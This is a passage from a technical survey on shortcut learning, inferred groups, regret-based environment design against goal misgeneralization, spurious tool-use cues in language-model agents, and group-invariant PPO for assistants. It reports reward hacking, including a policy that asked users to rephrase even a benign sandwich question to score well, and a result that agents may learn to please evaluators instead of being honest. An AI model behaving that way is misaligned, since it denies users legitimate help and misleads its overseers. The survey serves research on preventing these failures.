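$$\max_q \sum_e \big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\, \tilde R_e(w\cdot\tilde\Phi, q)\big\|, \qquad \tilde R_e(\Phi,q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell(\Phi(x_i),y_i)$$

Suppose the reference model for Colored MNIST uses only color. Creager and colleagues prove that a split that violates invariance as much as possible then puts the images whose color matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Color's accuracy drops from 100% in the first environment to 0% in the second, while shape's is 75% in both. In the original environments, color matches the label 80% and 90% of the time, so IRM penalizes the use of color much less. EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy with the inferred environments, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original ones and 13.8% for ERM.

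On Waterbirds, EIIL followed by group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true group labels. On CivilComments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% with the true group labels. The CivilComments experiment used a faster approximation of EIIL that separated the reference model's errors from its correct predictions. With this approximation, EIIL and JTT split the data in the same way and differ only in how they train the final model.

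### Hard examples and informative examples

An example is informative about a shortcut if the shortcut gives the wrong answer on it. But a model may also get an example wrong because the example is rare, difficult or mislabeled, and the loss alone does not show which reason applies.

JTT's error set on Waterbirds contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. The group frequencies reported by Liu and colleagues imply that about a quarter of the set was landbirds on water and about half was waterbirds on water. The background predicts the correct label for waterbirds on water, so they were probably in the set because waterbirds are only 23% of the training data. Upweighting them still helped, since removing them from the set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Part of JTT's gain therefore seems to come from balancing the two classes, which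 doesn't require inferring groups.

Liu and colleagues also replaced every image in the error set with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy stayed about the same, at 86.0%, so the benefit came from the mix of groups rather than the difficulty of the particular images.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula for how informative the mistakes are. Suppose a binary shortcut matches the label with probability $\rho$, and the model's prediction follows the shortcut with probability $1-\epsilon$ whether or not the shortcut is right. The share of the model's errors on which the shortcut fails is then

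$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the share is 72%. If the model departs from the shortcut more often, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, the share falls to 17%, so a better model can produce a less useful error set.

Mislabeled examples can make upweighting harmful. In Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are wrong. If the first model learns shape, all its errors are mislabeled images. With $\lambda = 3$, these images would count as much as all the correctly labeled ones together, and shape would no longer predict the label. If the first model learns color instead, its errors are the 15% of images whose color doesn't match the label, and upweighting them weakens the shortcut as intended. Environment inference treats confident mistakes on held-out examples as evidence of a minority group, but Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues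 (2023) note in *Discovering Environments with XRM* that research on label noise treats such mistakes as a sign of a wrong label.

### Two causal stories, one dataset

Even an algorithm that uses all the information in the inputs and labels may be unable to tell which feature is the shortcut. Suppose a developer has 800 images of digits, 400 from each of two sources, and both shape and color help predict the label. Two causal stories could explain the data:

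- Shape determines the label, with 25% errors. Color depends on the label and matches it in 80% of the images from source A and 90% of those from source B.
- Color determines the label, with 15% errors. Shape depends on the label and matches it in 80% of the images from source A and 70% of those from source B.

The expected numbers of images are:

| | Both match the label | Only shape matches | Only color matches | Neither matches |
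|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape story, source A | 240 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Shape story, source B | 270 | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| Color story, source A | 272 | 48 | 68 | 12 |
| Color story, source B | 238 | 42 | 102 | 18 |
| Both sources pooled, either story | 510 | 90 | 170 | 30 |

A developer who knows the sources can distinguish the two stories. In the shape story, shape matches the label in 300 images from each source, while color matches in 320 from A and 360 from B. In the color story, color matches in 340 images from each source, while shape matches in 320 from A and 280 from B. Pooling the sources makes the two datasets identical, so no algorithm can tell from the pooled data which feature to keep.

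The probabilities in this example come from *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022), which proves a general version. If a mixture of environments produces a distribution of inputs and labels, some other causal process produces the same distribution but has different invariant features, at least one of which was spurious in the original process. The theorem concerns the full distribution, so collecting more pooled data does not help.

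Lin and colleagues built image datasets for both stories and tested each method after the spurious feature had reversed:

| Method | Environments known | Test accuracy, shape story | Test accuracy, color story |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL discards color in both stories, so it does well in the shape story and badly in the color story. Preference data can have the same ambiguity. If shape stands for accuracy and color for length, then in the color story people actually want longer answers, and accuracy is only correlated with length.

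### The reference model has to learn the shortcut

EIIL and JTT work when the reference model has learned the shortcut and not the intended feature. They rely on this assumption in place of group labels. Creager and colleagues tested it by varying the label noise in Colored MNIST. With more than 20% noise, color predicted the label better than shape did, so the reference model learned color, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. With less than 10% noise, the reference model learned shape. ERM then did well on its own, but EIIL failed because its split led it to discard shape. With a reference model programmed to use only color, EIIL worked at every noise level.

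Most trained models use both features to some extent. The reference model on Waterbirds did too, but EIIL still improved on ERM there, and it worked better when Creager and colleagues only partly trained the reference model. They suspect networks learn easy features such as background color early in training. But choosing the right time to stop usually requires the labeled validation data that the method is meant to avoid.

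Pezeshki and colleagues' method, XRM, avoids this by making networks depend more on whatever they learn most easily. It trains two networks, each on half the data. When one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, XRM tends to replace that example's label with the mistaken prediction, so the other network learns the same mistake. After training, the examples that either network misclassifies form one environment and the rest form the other.

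With these environments, group DRO averaged 80.4% worst-group accuracy on the four standard datasets, compared with 80.5% using human labels. JTT averaged 76.2% with labeled validation data and 58.9% without it. XRM removes the need for group labels on these benchmarks, but it still relies on the easy feature being the wrong one to use. When Pezeshki and colleagues made shape the invariant feature in two versions of Colored MNIST, XRM with group DRO scored 71% and 82%. When they made color invariant, it scored 40% and 57%, while ERM scored 75% and 85%.

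This assumption is risky for a reward model. Some easy features may be real signs of quality, such as whether an answer addresses the question at all. If annotators choose inconsistently, many of the model's mistakes will also come from noise in the labels.

### Auxiliary information that resolves the ambiguity

Lin and colleagues supply the missing information through an auxiliary variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that assigns examples to $K$ environments while it trains the predictor:

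$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\ R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho,k}(\omega,\Phi) - R_{\rho,k}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the overall loss, $R_{\rho,k}$ is the loss in inferred environment $k$, $\omega$ is the classifier shared by all environments, and $\omega_k$ is one fitted to environment $k$ alone. The term in brackets is large when a separate classifier would do much better than the shared one, which suggests that the features in $\Phi$ relate differently to the label in that environment. ZIN searches for the split that makes this penalty largest and trains the representation to keep it small.

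ZIN can find the invariant features $X_v$ only if the auxiliary variable meets two conditions. Here, $H(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest possible expected loss when predicting $Y$ from $X$.

- *Invariance preservation:* $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z)) = H(Y\mid X_v)$ for every split $\rho$. Once the invariant features are known, no split based on $Z$ may say anything more about the label.
- *Non-invariance distinction:* for every spurious feature $X_s^k$, some split satisfies $H(Y\mid X_s^k) - H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z)) \geq C$ for a constant $C>0$. Each spurious feature must therefore have an unstable relation to the label in at least one split.

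Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient when, among other assumptions, the classifier is flexible enough and every feature adds some information about the label. Under similar assumptions, the conditions are also necessary. The method can discard an invariant feature if invariance preservation fails, or keep a spurious one if non-invariance distinction fails. The guarantees cover selecting among given features and learning linear combinations of them, but not general neural networks.

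EIIL violates invariance preservation because it can assign each example separately. In the 800-image dataset, it could put the images whose shape matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other, which would make shape look unstable in either story. A split based only on when or where each photograph was taken cannot use that match to assign images.

For preference data, $Z$ could be the date or website of a comparison, provided that people apply the same standard of quality across dates or websites. Annotator identity would be a poor choice if annotators have different standards, because it would help predict the preferred answer even when the quality of both answers is known. Lin and colleagues also rule out anything that directly causes the label or results from it, such as a satisfaction rating given after the choice.

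In a simulation where a spurious correlation changed over time, ZIN used the time of each example and reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment. IRM, which was given the true environments, reached 85.5%, ERM 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%. On real house sales, ZIN used the year of construction and had a mean squared error of 0.48 in the worst test period, compared with 0.67 for ERM.

ZIN's accuracy depends on which auxiliary variables it uses. In one task, smiling correlated with gender in photographs of celebrities. With one other facial attribute as auxiliary information, ZIN's worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. With seven attributes it rose to 67.3%, below the 75.0% of IRM, which received the gender labels. After training on satellite images from other continents, ZIN reached 66.1% on images from Africa using location and 62.5% using climate, while EIIL reached 64.8%. Lin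 and colleagues attribute the lower score with climate to the fact that climate itself helps predict land cover, which violates invariance preservation.

### Several shortcuts at once

Splitting the data into inferred groups can expose one shortcut and leave another hidden. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) derives two criteria that inferred groups must meet.

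*Falsity exposure* requires that no function of the spurious features both predicts the label and has the same relation to it in every group. Suppose two spurious features, color and a small patch, both predict the label, color is the stronger predictor, and the two are independent given the label. A reference model follows color when they disagree, so it misclassifies the images whose color indicates the wrong label. The patch is equally reliable among the images the model classifies correctly and those it misclassifies, so an invariance method that uses these two sets as groups discards color and keeps the patch.

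*Label balance* requires every group to have the same proportions of each label. When Chen and colleagues applied EIIL's split to MultiNLI, the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. Suppose an intended feature points to the right label 75% of the time, whichever label is right. When it points to the first label, that label is correct about 90% of the time in the first group and 34% in the second, so the penalty would treat the feature as unstable.

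Their method, SCILL, divides the examples at the median score of a reference model and keeps dividing the resulting groups until a statistical test no longer finds a large difference in scores between the labels within a group. It then weights the examples so that every group has the same label proportions and trains a model with an invariance penalty. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting model does not depend on the spurious features if the reference model uses only those features and predicts as well as those features allow.

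They tested the method on digits with a misleading color and patch, and on HANS, a set of sentence pairs where word overlap no longer indicates that one sentence follows from the other. Test accuracy with the IRM penalty was:

| Method | Digits: ordinary validation | Digits: oracle selection | HANS: ordinary validation | HANS: oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.6 | 54.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 |
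| EIIL | 50.6 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| SCILL | 62.5 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 68.7 |

Without the label weights, SCILL scored about the same as ERM under ordinary validation (51.0% on the digits and 64.3% on HANS), so its better groups weren't enough on their own.

The HANS result depends on researchers knowing the shortcut, because they chose the reference model's syntactic features by hand. The theory also assumes that intended and spurious features are independent once the label is known. Completeness and length violate this assumption in preference data, since complete answers tend to be longer even among the preferred ones.

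### Can a pretrained model supply the missing information?

Pretrained models add information from outside the dataset, and the easiest way to use it is to label a feature someone has already named. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) gives CLIP the names of suspected spurious features and uses its predictions as group labels. In three tests, the larger of two CLIP models assigned these labels with a worst-group accuracy between 72.0% and 97.1%. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find the examples that fit a description written by the user. This could greatly reduce the work of labeling sycophancy, but a person still has to suggest sycophancy as a feature to look for.

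Other methods also generate the suggestions. In *LADDER* (2024), a language model proposes attributes whose absence might explain an image classifier's errors, and the method checks whether the error rate is higher on images without them. *BiasEdit* (2026) extracts keywords from images and selects those that a statistical test links most strongly to a label. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses captions and a language model to find unexpected associations without labeled groups. These methods can find shortcuts that a developer had not considered, but *GH-ESD* (2025), which describes a related method, warns that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete.

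An association with the label also doesn't show that a feature is spurious. Even with perfect captions giving the shape and color of every digit in the 800-image dataset, the counts would be consistent with either feature being the spurious one. To tell which, a pretrained model would need information about what the labels are supposed to mean. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) argues that language models may contain such information, because training on text from many contexts resembles training in many environments. That seems plausible for birds, since it is common knowledge that a bird's background does not determine its species. It is less plausible for the length of an answer, because how much detail people want varies by person and question.

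A pretrained model may also have learned the shortcut it is supposed to find. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) describes CLIP as prone to spurious correlations even without fine-tuning, and *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identifies 124 spurious patterns for testing large vision-language models. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) sketches a procedure in which a language model proposes different perspectives on a question, answers from each, and keeps what the answers have in common. He notes that this can expose the effects of framing but not errors shared across the model's whole training corpus. Finding those would require other models, retrieved documents or experiments.

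People can supply some of the missing information with less work if an algorithm chooses what to ask them. Choosing well is difficult because the inputs alone do not reveal which features are invariant and which are spurious (*Active Learning of Robust Models*, 2026). In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had an algorithm select errors in toxicity classification and used an annotator's answers about whether the errors belonged to the same group. The best algorithms reached competitive accuracy on several groups predefined by people, using 2–10% of the available group labels.

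## Reinforcement learning agents trained with a misleading cue

Environment inference searches for counterexamples to a shortcut in data that a developer already has. In reinforcement learning, developers often generate the training situations, so they can also add counterexamples. Adding them works well when developers know what to vary. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in some training levels of their game, agents became less likely to run past it during testing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that random placement in 2% of levels was enough to prevent the failure. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, an agent trained with coins in the rightmost fifth of each level learned to collect coins anywhere.

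These researchers knew that the coin's position was the misleading cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask whether an algorithm can find rare counterexamples and train on them more often when nobody has specified the cue.

### Regret, proxy goals and distinguishing levels

A *level* $\theta$ is one complete training situation, such as a maze with its walls, starting point and goal. Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the average return that policy $\pi$ earns in that level under the reward function $R$. The policy's regret is its shortfall from the best possible return there:

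$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

A *proxy goal* is a reward function that differs from the true goal but leads to much the same behavior in most training levels. If a mouse must find cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze, "reach the corner" is a proxy for "reach the cheese." In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so training there never discourages the proxy. In a *distinguishing* level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than a constant $C$. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing.

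Suppose a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over the training levels, but finite training only gets within some $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy within that range pursues the proxy goal in every level. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$ in training. Its average loss in deployment is more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.8$, the average loss is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.8 in deployment.

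The alternative objective is minimax expected regret:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is any distribution over the levels, and an adversary picks the one where the policy's average regret is highest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective earns a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on every distribution over the same levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training. If the agent can see the whole level, one policy can act optimally in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution. Conversely, any policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective.

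The same $\varepsilon$ is a much stricter requirement in the second theorem than in the first. An average loss of 0.01 is compatible with failing completely on 1% of levels, while a worst-case regret of 0.01 rules out any such failure. The second theorem therefore guarantees good generalization if training succeeds, but it does not show that training will succeed. The guarantee also covers only the levels that the adversary can choose, so it does not apply to deployment situations outside that set.

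The guarantee weakens when the agent cannot see everything that matters. If two levels look the same but require different actions, no policy can have zero regret in both. The agent's possible shortfall in deployment then grows by the difference between the lowest achievable worst-case regret and the regret unavoidable in deployment. AI assistants often face this problem because users who want different things can type the same prompt. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes a related problem. Once the agent reaches the lowest possible worst-case regret, the adversary samples only levels where the agent cannot improve, and learning stalls. The paper proposes a refined objective that avoids this.

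### Why low reward is the wrong signal

Maximin also trains for the worst case, by maximizing reward on the levels where the agent earns least. An adversary that minimizes reward can wall off the cheese so that every policy earns zero. Regret in that maze is also zero, so building it doesn't help an adversary that maximizes regret.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced regret-based level design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They train a second agent alongside the main one and reward an adversary for building levels where the second agent does better than the main one, so a level that neither can solve earns the adversary nothing. They also prove that when every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret selects such a policy, a guarantee that maximin lacks.

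When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried maximin training, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the mazes the adversary stored, compared with 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even on the kinds of levels that were common in training.

Group DRO resembles maximin, because it minimizes the worst group's loss without subtracting the lowest loss achievable on that group. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show the consequence with two sources of numbers. Source 1 always produces 0.1, and source 2 produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A developer must choose a single prediction, either 0.3 or 0.6, and pays the squared error:

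| Prediction | Loss on source 1 | Loss on source 2 | Worst loss | Regret on source 1 | Regret on source 2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the worst loss selects 0.6, which lowers the loss on the noisy source by 0.03 and raises it on the other by 0.21. Minimizing the worst regret selects 0.3. In preference data, minimizing the worst loss could similarly put more weight on a group of comparisons on which annotators often disagree, although no reward model could do much better on that group.

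Minimizing worst-case regret can also lead to a bad choice. In another example from Agarwal and Zhang, one predictor has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, and another has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The lowest achievable losses on these distributions are 0 and 0.4, so the first predictor's worst regret is 0.5 and the second's is just over 0.5. Minimax regret therefore selects the first predictor, although the second is almost as good on one distribution and far better on the other.

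### Three mazes with planted proxies

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their theory in three grid worlds, each a 13-by-13 maze with a mouse that can move in four directions:

| World | True goal | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish |
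| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys as well as chests |

They set the share of training levels from the distinguishing generator to 0, to values from 0.00001 to 0.1, and to 1, then tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

The ordinary method was domain randomization, which draws new levels from the fixed training mixture throughout. The researchers compared it with two adversarial methods:

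- *Prioritized level replay (PLR)* keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. It draws new levels from the same mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each, keeps those with the highest estimates, and trains only on levels from the buffer.
- *ACCEL* also makes small random edits to levels in the buffer and keeps the edited versions if their estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point, for example, but could not separate the cheese from its usual cue or change the numbers of keys and chests.

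Both methods need the best possible return in a level to calculate regret. The *max-latest* estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level, which a developer can record in any environment. The *oracle-latest* estimate uses the true maximum, which the researchers computed by searching the maze. Each estimate then subtracts the current policy's average return.

To prevent goal misgeneralization, domain randomization needed about 10% distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. With smaller shares, agents still earned high returns on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they headed for the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys. Their low scores on distinguishing levels therefore reflected goal misgeneralization rather than a loss of skill.

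In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with the oracle estimate was highly robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000. PLR with the max-latest estimate was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall. Even agents that did well on average sometimes handled certain cheese positions badly.

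All methods trained for the same number of steps, but the adversarial methods took nearly twice as long to run because they also had to play levels to score them. This extra computation does not explain their advantage in Cheese on a Dish. Training with domain randomization for 1,500 million steps helped somewhat, but at the lowest shares it still did not match most regret-based methods at 200 million.

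The researchers had made the dish an especially strong cue by repeating its position in six channels of the agent's input, while the cheese's position appeared in only one. When the dish also had one channel, every method was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Adding channels made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. A salient cue therefore seems to increase the number of counterexamples ordinary training needs.

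Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect without planting a proxy. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape, some on one object and others on two in sequence, and then let them choose between pairs of objects. Shape generally influenced the choices more than color did. Agents trained on a second object kept some preference for features of the first. The second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so keeping the old preference did not reduce their reward. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether later counterexamples could remove a learned goal.

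### How the search for counterexamples fails

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse than domain randomization. Chests are scarce in that world's distinguishing levels, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return there by chance, and its best return so far can be well below the true maximum. Suppose an agent could open three chests quickly but has never opened more than two, and now opens two every time. Ignoring the discount for slower collection, its true regret is 1 but its estimated regret is 0. The adversary would then drop the level from the buffer even though the agent still needs to train on it. These errors hurt ACCEL more than PLR, probably because ACCEL's edits let it move further toward levels with misleading estimates.

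Practical regret estimates share this weakness. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two of them, including one close to max-latest, in a simulated robot navigation task. The scores did not reliably identify levels the agent could solve only some of the time, and agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. True regret worked well in simpler settings where the researchers could calculate it. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, point out that an estimate based on the best return so far can be high only after at least one good run, which is unlikely on the hardest levels.

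Both groups propose replacements that improved performance in their own tests. Rutherford and colleagues select levels by learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This score is highest at a success rate of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes learnability as a prevailing alternative to regret. Mead and colleagues compare a run's outcome with the highest return that the agent's value estimates predicted during the run. Because those estimates can be too optimistic about impossible levels, Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved.

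Both replacements could miss goal misgeneralization. An agent that always runs to the corner may never reach cheese placed elsewhere, even if it could easily get there. Its success rate on levels with cheese elsewhere is then zero, and both rules discard those levels as too hard. Random exploration might produce enough successes to prevent this, but these studies measured whether agents became more capable, so they do not show whether it does.

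Replay fails completely if the training mixture contains no distinguishing levels, since PLR can only reuse levels it has drawn. ACCEL also failed in this case when it used the edits from the main experiments. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed an edit to move the cheese to a random position, or to swap the usual numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL succeeded even with no distinguishing levels in the mixture. The edits created distinguishing levels, and the adversary kept them because the agent's regret on them was high. A developer who doesn't know the misleading cue would need an editor that varies every feature that might be the cue.

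### A tag that triggers a web search

Language-model agents can also learn misleading cues during reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on 500 factual questions and 500 math problems. The agent could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. In each run, the researchers added one irrelevant cue to either every factual question or every math problem. Three of the six cues suggested searching, such as a tag resembling a web index label, and were added to the factual questions. The other three suggested programming, such as a code notebook header, and were added to the math problems.

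After training, they gave the agent the same math problems with and without the cue. Any increase in searches had to come from the cue, since searching the web doesn't help with these problems. The increases, in percentage points, were:

| Cue on factual training questions | DeepMath | GSM8K | DeepMath, with tool-necessity reward | GSM8K, with tool-necessity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use answer tags | 21.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
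| Web-index tag | 19.9 | 39.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reference tag | 7.7 | 20.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

DeepMath supplied the training problems, and GSM8K is a separate set of school math problems. The largest increase was from 0.9% to 40.1%. In that case, accuracy was 83.0% with the cue and 84.4% without it, so a test of final answers would hardly have revealed the problem. The answer-tag instruction did more visible harm, since accuracy on GSM8K was 81.6% with it and 93.4% without it.

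The programming cues caused no comparable increase in unnecessary Python use on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to competence, since the agent had learned to use search well but had made little progress with Python. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between about 45% and 50% on math.

A further experiment swapped the pairings to separate competence from the meaning of the cues. Search cues on math problems led to almost no extra use of Python on factual questions. Programming cues on factual questions increased searches on math problems by at most 3.5 points, although the agent had learned to search well. Competence was therefore not enough unless the cue also suggested the tool. The evidence that competence is necessary comes from one learned tool and one unlearned tool, with a single training run per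 condition, so some other difference between search and Python could explain the result.

The tool-necessity reward in the table's last two columns subtracts 0.5 for each unnecessary tool call. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges a call unnecessary if a competent model could answer the question without the tool. The penalty nearly eliminated searches on math problems, and accuracy was about the same as or higher than after training without a cue. But Yang and colleagues report the effect only on math, where the agent should never search. A competent model can answer many factual questions from memory, so the penalty may have discouraged searching in general. Testing this would require measuring how often the agent still searches when it needs to.

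The paper defines worst-group risk and discusses group DRO and IRM as related work, but it did not train an agent with either. Its results still suggest when a group-robust objective could help. With every cued question factual, the group of cued math problems is empty, and no weighting of the training groups can make up for that. Yang and colleagues also varied the share of cued examples that called for search, using the answer-tag instruction:

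| Cued examples that call for search | Cued counterexamples | Extra searches on DeepMath | Extra searches on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

With 30% or more counterexamples, the agent mostly stopped using the shortcut when trained with the ordinary reward for correct answers. A developer with only 20% counterexamples could label the groups and sample them equally, so that the agent sees as many cued math problems as cued factual questions. This would probably remove most of the shortcut, though repeating a small set of problems provides less variety than adding new ones.

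### Counterexamples need the right reward

Ordinary training needed anywhere from 1% counterexamples in Cheese on a Dish to about 30% in the tool-use experiment, so a developer cannot rely on a standard percentage. Regret-based training can work with a much smaller share, but it still needs some way to produce at least a few counterexamples.

Regret-based training also needs a reward that is correct on the levels where the cue is misleading. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume such a reward. The assumption is easy to satisfy in a maze, where a program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. If the program also rewarded reaching an empty corner, a mouse that went there would appear to have little or no regret. The adversary would then not favor those mazes, and training on them anyway would reinforce the proxy. A reward model biased toward longer responses would cause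 the same problem.

Correct rewards throughout training are not sufficient either if the evaluator can make mistakes elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on such an evaluator's feedback may learn to predict what the evaluator will approve instead of to be honest, even if every evaluation in training is correct. When the evaluator is right, the honest answer and the approved answer are the same, so no training question distinguishes the two goals. Only a question that the evaluator gets wrong would distinguish them, and its feedback on that question would reward the wrong answer. The correct reward has to come from somewhere else, such as an experiment or a person with better information.

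## Group-invariant policy training for an AI assistant

A program can rarely check the answers of an assistant trained with RLHF, and nobody labels the prompts on which a shortcut fails. Zheng and colleagues (ICLR 2024) claim that an invariance penalty still improves generalization. Their method infers groups during PPO training and penalizes the policy for getting more reward on one group than on another.

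Zheng and colleagues were responding to two problems with PPO. Rewards rise quickly on easy prompts but slowly on hard ones, and the policy sometimes finds a way to score well without answering. They give the example of a policy that asked the user to rephrase every harmful prompt. It did the same when a user asked about eating a peanut butter sandwich near a coworker with an allergy.

### How the algorithm infers groups and uses them

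PPO trains a policy, which writes the answers, and a critic, which predicts the return. Zheng and colleagues add a classifier to the critic's last layer. For each trajectory $\tau$, meaning a prompt with a sampled answer, the classifier gives a probability $p_\phi(g\mid\tau)$ of belonging to group $g$. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
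2. The classifier assigns the trajectories to groups, and the algorithm computes each group's average return.
3. The policy changes to raise the overall return and reduce the variance between groups.
4. The classifier changes to increase that variance.

Write $a_t$ for the answer's token at position $t$, $s_t$ for the text before it, and $R_t$ for the reward from that point on. With $n_g$ trajectories in group $g$, the group's return is

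$$R_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ \sum_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,R_t$$

(Policy-gradient formulas usually have the logarithm of the probability here.) For $M$ groups, the variance term is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{var}}(\theta,\phi) = \mathrm{Var}\big(R_{g_1}(\theta),\dots,R_{g_M}(\theta)\big)$$

The classifier maximizes this term, while the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,R_t\Big] - \beta_{\text{policy}}\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{var}}(\theta,\phi)$$

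The policy's penalty is the same as in V-REx, but with returns instead of losses. As in EIIL, the groups are chosen to violate invariance as much as possible, but here they keep changing as the policy learns. The main experiments used two groups and $\beta_{\text{policy}} = 0.01$.

Suppose four answers have returns of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Putting the last answer in its own group gives group averages of 2 and 10, which have a variance of 16. Splitting the answers into a lower and an upper pair gives averages of 1.5 and 6.5, which have a variance of 6.25. The objective therefore favors separating high returns from low ones, even if one group is tiny. The classifier can only approximate such a split, because it has to predict each answer's group from the critic's features.

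### A KL penalty that depends on the group

The method also uses the groups to adjust the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting model. If $g_{\text{high}}$ is the group with the higher return, the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_\psi(x,y) - \eta\; p_\phi(g_{\text{high}}\mid x,y)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

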